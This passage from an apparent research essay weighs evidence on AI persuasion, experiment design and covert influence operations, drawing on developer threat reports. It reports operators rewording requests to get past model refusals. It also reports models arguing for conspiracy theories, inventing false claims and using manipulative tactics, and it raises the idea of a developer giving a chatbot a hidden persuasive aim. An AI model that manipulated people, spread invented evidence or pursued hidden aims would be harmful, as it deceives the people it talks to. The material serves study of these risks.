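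People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might, for example, appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting its arguments.

Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring opinion change, but the count still matters if manipulation is wrong even when it fails. Simulated conversations give an imperfect count, because Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with people.

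### Whether the tests are too weak

Linch argues that experiments probably don't bring out current models' full persuasive ability. One sign is the gap between GPT-4o's results in OpenAI's ratings and in the secret Reddit experiment, where its accounts lied about who they were. Real manipulators would also lie, which an ethical study can't do. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds, supplements and charities because causing real harm would be unethical. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically on deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

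Experiments also lag behind the models. A study may take a year from design to publication, by which time developers have released several newer models and users have found better ways to prompt them.

The opposing argument, which Linch finds more convincing overall, is that persuasive effects already look larger in the laboratory than outside it. Despite the experiments in which AI beat experts, Linch places its general persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional, because AI persuasion seems to have had little visible effect in the world. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and that few people may give a persuasive chatbot that much attention unless someone pays them. AISI also considers it unclear how many people would choose to have such conversations.

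The two arguments are compatible because they concern different quantities. Better elicitation raises the effect on a person who is already talking to the model. The effect on a population also depends on how many people start a conversation, how long they stay and how long their new opinion lasts. A laboratory test can therefore understate how persuasive a model could be in conversation while overstating its effect on a population.

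Developers mostly need to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, and a laboratory test can show this even if its absolute numbers are too high. But the comparison is fair only if both models get equally good elicitation. If the new model benefits more from thinking mode or from choosing between drafts, a test without them will miss part of the increase.

### A test of several kinds of deliberation at once

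A factorial experiment tests several factors at the same time by randomly choosing a setting of each one for every participant. A test of deliberation could use these four:

| Factor | Basic setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | Off | On |
| Drafts | One of 12, picked at random | The one a scorer ranks highest |
| Reader data | None | A profile of the reader |
| Length | Capped | Free |

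Four factors with two settings each give 16 versions of the persuader (2⁴). To measure the effect of thinking mode, researchers compare everyone assigned to the eight versions with thinking on to everyone assigned to the other eight. The comparisons for the other three factors use the same people. With a separate control group, researchers could also measure the total persuasive effect of each version.

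All versions of the model should take the same time to reply so that delay doesn't affect the comparison. For a safety test, it makes sense to give the model no profile in the basic setting, rather than another person's, because this shows how much a user would gain by obtaining a profile.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the 5% significance level, the formula given earlier for the number of people per arm (each side of a comparison) becomes

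n = 15.7 × SD² / d²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the adjusted final opinions. With an assumed SD of 20 points, it gives:

| Difference to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 25,100 |
| 1 point | 6,300 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 250 |

The assumed SD is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues compared debaters before and after coaching, with about 1,000 conversations in each group, and their confidence interval was about ±1.5 points. This implies an SD of roughly 18, which would reduce the sample needed to detect a 1-point difference to about 5,100 per arm.

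For each of the four factors, the factorial test compares one half of the participants with the other half, so it could detect a 1-point effect of any factor with about 12,600 people. Each of the 16 versions would have about 790 people. Four separate experiments of the same precision would need about 50,000 people in total.

The factorial test could also show whether one factor changes the effect of another, for example whether thinking mode helps more when length is unrestricted. But testing this means comparing two differences, each based on half of the participants, which doubles the standard error. Detecting a 1-point interaction would therefore take about 50,000 people, four times as many as detecting a 1-point main effect.

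A single small study can't settle whether thinking mode makes a model more persuasive. Suppose thinking mode adds 1 point, and a study has 100 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/100), or 2.8 points, so a difference must be about 5.5 points to be statistically significant, and the chance of getting one is about 6%. Any significant result would be at least five times the size of the true effect, and about one in six would point in the wrong direction. Pooling some 60 such studies would give enough people to detect a 1-point effect, but the result would be reliable only if the studies used similar methods and researchers also published the null results.

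The published safety tests are larger than that, but still too small to detect modest gains. In Google's test, 421 of the 610 people talked with a chatbot. Assuming a standard deviation of 20, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 4 points if 421 people talked with each model, or about 5.5 points if the 421 were split between them. The true minimums are probably larger, because Google compared the odds of particular outcomes, which usually takes more people than comparing averages. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have been 2 or 3 points more persuasive without showing a significant gain.

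A larger test would be a modest expense for a major developer. Hackenburg and colleagues paid persuadees about £12 an hour. At that rate, 12,600 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £35,000, excluding platform fees and pay for the time spent on survey questions.

A developer that only wants to know whether its usual test understates the risk could start with a smaller experiment with two arms, one with every factor at its basic setting and one with every factor at its stronger setting. If the stronger settings together add 3 points, about 700 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference. But the factors could offset each other. For example, thinking mode might make the model hedge, which would cancel the gain from a better choice of drafts. If the smaller experiment found no difference, the developer would still need the full factorial test to rule out offsetting effects.

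## Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to use deceptive or covert means to change what people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it. This is close to the definition in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report that covers operations the company found and stopped on its own service. A political party that openly runs a chatbot to argue for its policies is campaigning, but it is running an influence operation if it pays for a thousand fake accounts that pose as local residents. The Zurich experiment on Reddit used some of the same methods, though for research.

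### What a better message would add

Persuasion experiments start at the point where someone is already reading. An operation first has to find people and get their attention, and its effect has to survive until it matters:

total effect = people approached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that lasts.

Suppose an operation approaches a million people about the car ban and 1% of them have a proper conversation with its chatbot. These conversations move opinion by 10 points on average, and 15% of that change remains months later. The table adds up the lasting change across everyone.

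| Scenario | Conversations | Effect per conversation | Total lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10 points | 15,000 points |
| Messages 10% more persuasive | 10,000 | 11 points | 16,500 points |
| Twice as many people engage | 20,000 | 10 points | 30,000 points |

If deliberation made each conversation 10% more effective, it would add 1,500 points, while doubling engagement would add 15,000. Because the factors multiply, a 10% rise in any of them has the same effect, but engagement has far more room to rise. It could go from 1% to 2% if the operation had a better list of contacts or a more popular account. To gain as much from persuasion alone, each conversation would have to move people by 20 points, and even the most persuasive combinations in the 2025 experiments averaged 15.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that, for digital content in general, exposure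 varies much more than persuasiveness does.

The formula treats the four factors as independent, but they probably aren't. People who answer a stranger's political message may already be interested in the subject or agree with the sender, so the effect on them could differ from the effect on paid participants. Deliberation might also increase engagement, for example by producing a better opening line, but experiments that pay everyone to take part can't measure this.

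### How long the effect lasts

The study comparing AI with expert persuaders has the longest follow-up of AI conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated the same issues again, most of them about ten months after first taking part.

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
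|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The human persuaders' remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's was above zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share that lasts could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. That uncertainty changes the total in the car-ban example far more than any plausible gain from deliberation would.

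The follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though there was some reason to expect it to. Psychologists have found that opinions last longer when people have thought an argument through, and the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to do so. A model's deliberation may make its arguments more memorable, but testing that would be very hard. If thinking mode improved the immediate effect by 10% and the same share of the effect lasted, the difference months later would be about 0.2 points. By the formula in the previous section, detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group.

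The follow-up also measured opinion only once after the effect had faded. An operation aimed at an election needs its effect to last only until polling day, and a conversation the evening before could retain close to 100% of its effect.

### From opinions to actions

Fading is not a problem when the goal is an action, because a donation or a signature counts even if the person later loses interest. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but most of the AI's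 lead came from larger gifts.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 and asked again for a donation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Linch also doubts that the AI's lead on such small sums would carry over to ordinary donations. Canvassers may also be at a disadvantage in a text chat.

An influence operation that aims to prompt action may need different messages from one that aims to change opinions. In the 2026 study of political actions described in the first section, the effects on attitudes did not match the effects on petition signing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Political scientists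 call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation.

Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the amount people felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition, but at -0.15 with the effect on signing it. If deliberation makes models more persuasive by helping them find better facts, it should therefore do little to help an operation get sympathisers to act.

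Deliberation might still help a model choose a strategy for each person. The most effective prompt for signing described seven strategies and let the model choose and combine them during the conversation. It raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. In the 2025 experiments on attitudes, a similar prompt did worse than an instruction to use facts, so choosing a strategy for each person may be more useful for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. But the best single strategy, helping people plan when and how they would act, raised signing by 21.2 points, so the freedom to choose added at most 2.5 points.

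### What operators used models for

Anthropic described nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, where one means the content stayed within a single community on one platform. The table covers the eight operations with a clear rating and uses Anthropic's attributions.

| Operation | How far the model planned or tailored messages | Reach |
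|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote batches of 50 posts on themes the operator had already chosen | 1 |
| A French advertising firm's network of about 70 fake news sites | Rewrote the same stories with different slants for different countries | 2 |
| A commercial election platform in Malaysia | Helped to profile voters by constituency | 2 |
| A network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Imitated a real activist and profiled individual contacts | 2 |
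| Three Iranian state-aligned operations | Wrote campaign plans and manuals, and adapted content into several languages | 3 |
| Fake news for rural viewers in Bangladesh | Produced simple, emotional stories in fixed batches | 3 |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Worked from a standing plan, and profiled politicians and journalists | 3 |
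| A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Turned the operator's talking points into scripts and posts | 4 |

Operators used models to plan and tailor, but the operations that did more of this didn't reach further. The operation with the widest reach in the table broadcast daily on an FM radio station, and its operator had done most of the planning before using Claude. The network that profiled individuals most closely reached only category two. In the ninth case, people working for Russian state media used Claude as a kind of sub-editor, and their material went out through channels that already had an audience.

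Anthropic concluded that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. In the Kenyan case, it judged that the model was useful to the operator mainly for volume and the appearance of authenticity. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little observable response.

The low ratings are limited evidence about the operations' influence for three reasons. Anthropic stopped several operations early that might otherwise have grown. It chose notable cases from those it had caught, so the sample excludes any it missed. The scale also measures how widely content spreads, not whether it changes minds. The Iranian opposition network held private conversations with people who, as far as Anthropic knows, thought they were talking to the activist. A few dozen such conversations could matter a great deal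 to the people involved and still be rated category two.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) supports the view that distribution matters more than wording. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, under six accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers had 57.

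OpenAI took this as a sign that the number of followers mattered most. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its post got about 2,600 times as many views. Followers alone don't explain the remaining factor of about 3.6, some of which could come from better wording, the platform's ranking of posts, or luck. Even if wording explained all of it, the choice of account would have mattered about 200 times as much.

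Two other operations in the same report had almost no success on social media but placed articles in real news outlets. One defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, yet some regional news sites ran its articles. The other published commentary on African news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't appear to exist. OpenAI rated both at the low end of category four. These operations may have needed to persuade editors most of all, and a well-written article could help with that.

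Some operations barely depend on persuasion. OpenAI banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement whose status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The tactics included forging documents, impersonating US officials, and filing false complaints to get critics' accounts removed, a tactic that a more persuasive model wouldn't help much.

### Refusals and accuracy rules

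The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. Later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help. Anthropic also describes operators who tried to work around refusals. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian project, the operator tried milder wording.

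Experiments give a better measure of how much such barriers reduce persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0-100 scale.

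| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | -11.0 |

OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Adding one instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by roughly two thirds and left the beneficial effect about as large. The study had no control group, but in earlier studies of this kind, people who talked about something else hardly changed their beliefs.

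The accuracy rule worked in two ways. In 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it had set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85% the model did as it was told, but with weaker material. If x is the average effect of these, then

0.85 × x - 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.6,

which makes x about 7.9 points. So of the 7.3 points that the rule removed, about 4 came from weaker arguments and about 3 from conversations in which the model declined or changed sides. This differs from the example of refusals in the section on private reasoning, where a refusal had no effect on the person. Here, a model that changed sides did more good than one that stayed silent.

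The remaining 7.9 points show the limits of an accuracy rule. A model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a link. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Deliberation could plausibly help a model mislead this way, since choosing true facts that mislead takes more planning than making things up, but none of the experiments tested this.

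A fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions told them they could invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims when told to do so | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | -14.0 |

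GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was told to promote, so the people assigned to it ended up believing the theory less. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, though its share of false claims was about half theirs, which again suggests that a model's persuasiveness doesn't come from falsehood. The experiment varied the model but not its reasoning setting, so it can't show whether private reasoning led GPT-5.2 to refuse.

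Costello and colleagues also looked at whether people would pass the theory on, which matters for the reach calculation because each convinced person who posts about a theory exposes others to it. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude and Grok argued for one, it rose by only 8 or 9 points, which could be chance, and Gemini's effect was smaller still. People whose belief in a conspiracy theory had grown slightly were apparently still wary of saying so in public. This is encouraging, but intentions in a survey may not match what people do among friends who agree with them.

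Corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its original level. But every participant received the correction immediately, from the same researchers who had misled them, while the targets of a real influence operation may never receive one.

### Whether attention is the limit

One of two ways to read this evidence is that influence operations were never limited by a lack of persuasiveness. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and argues that it is harder to get someone's attention or shift a view they already hold. The lack of visible effects that Linch emphasises fits this reading.

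The car-ban example shows why real-world effects would be hard to see. Averaged over the million people, 15,000 points is a change of 0.015 points, which no poll could detect. To move the average by a lasting 1 point, the operation would have to hold conversations with two thirds of the population. If the vote came before any of the effect had faded, a tenth would be enough, but that is still 100,000 conversations in a short time. If attention is what limits these operations, we would therefore expect to see no visible effects. Their absence is weaker evidence about how persuasive the models are with the people they reach.

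The disagreement is also partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a community takes for granted. A chatbot that beats a debater in a 14-minute chat may be poor at all of these.

Political campaigns are now trying to hold conversations with voters by text message. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), companies train bots to sound like a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once, while gathering data on what they care about. Some people in the industry expect this to transform campaigning, while others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that use the bots mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. We would learn more about engagement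 from these campaigns' reply rates, along with data on a randomly chosen group of voters who got no texts, than from another laboratory study.

On the second reading, cheap and skilled persuasion shifts power even if attention stays scarce. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. A message that was 10% more persuasive at the same cost would lower this to between $44 and $68. That saves less than the switch to AI itself, but it would still be worthwhile for a campaign that spends millions. AI can also save on staff, according to the threat reports. Anthropic found operators using Claude for planning documents and databases that would otherwise have needed a whole office.

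Hackenburg and colleagues describe several ways that power could shift. Wealthy companies, campaigns and governments might buy the best systems to replace their professional persuaders. If everyone can buy them, small charities and local activists might compete better with larger rivals. Or developers could gain the advantage, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The difference between GPT-5.2 and the other three models on conspiracy theories shows that these decisions already have large effects.

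Developers can't make that decision for models that people run on their own computers. In the 2025 experiments, selecting among a small Llama model's replies made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, and the Chinese operation that OpenAI described used locally run models. An operator with a modest model and a good scorer could do without ChatGPT or Claude. Deliberation seems most likely to matter for influence operations of this kind, since it adds most to the models that no company monitors. Such an operator would still have to compete for people's limited attention.

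The shortage doesn't apply to the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to one every week, sometimes about politics, and they start the conversation themselves. If a developer, or someone with control over its models, gave a chatbot a hidden aim, the first two factors in the formula would already be very large, and a gain of 10% per conversation would apply to an enormous number of conversations. Costello and colleagues expect that most current models would comply with such an instruction and probably succeed.
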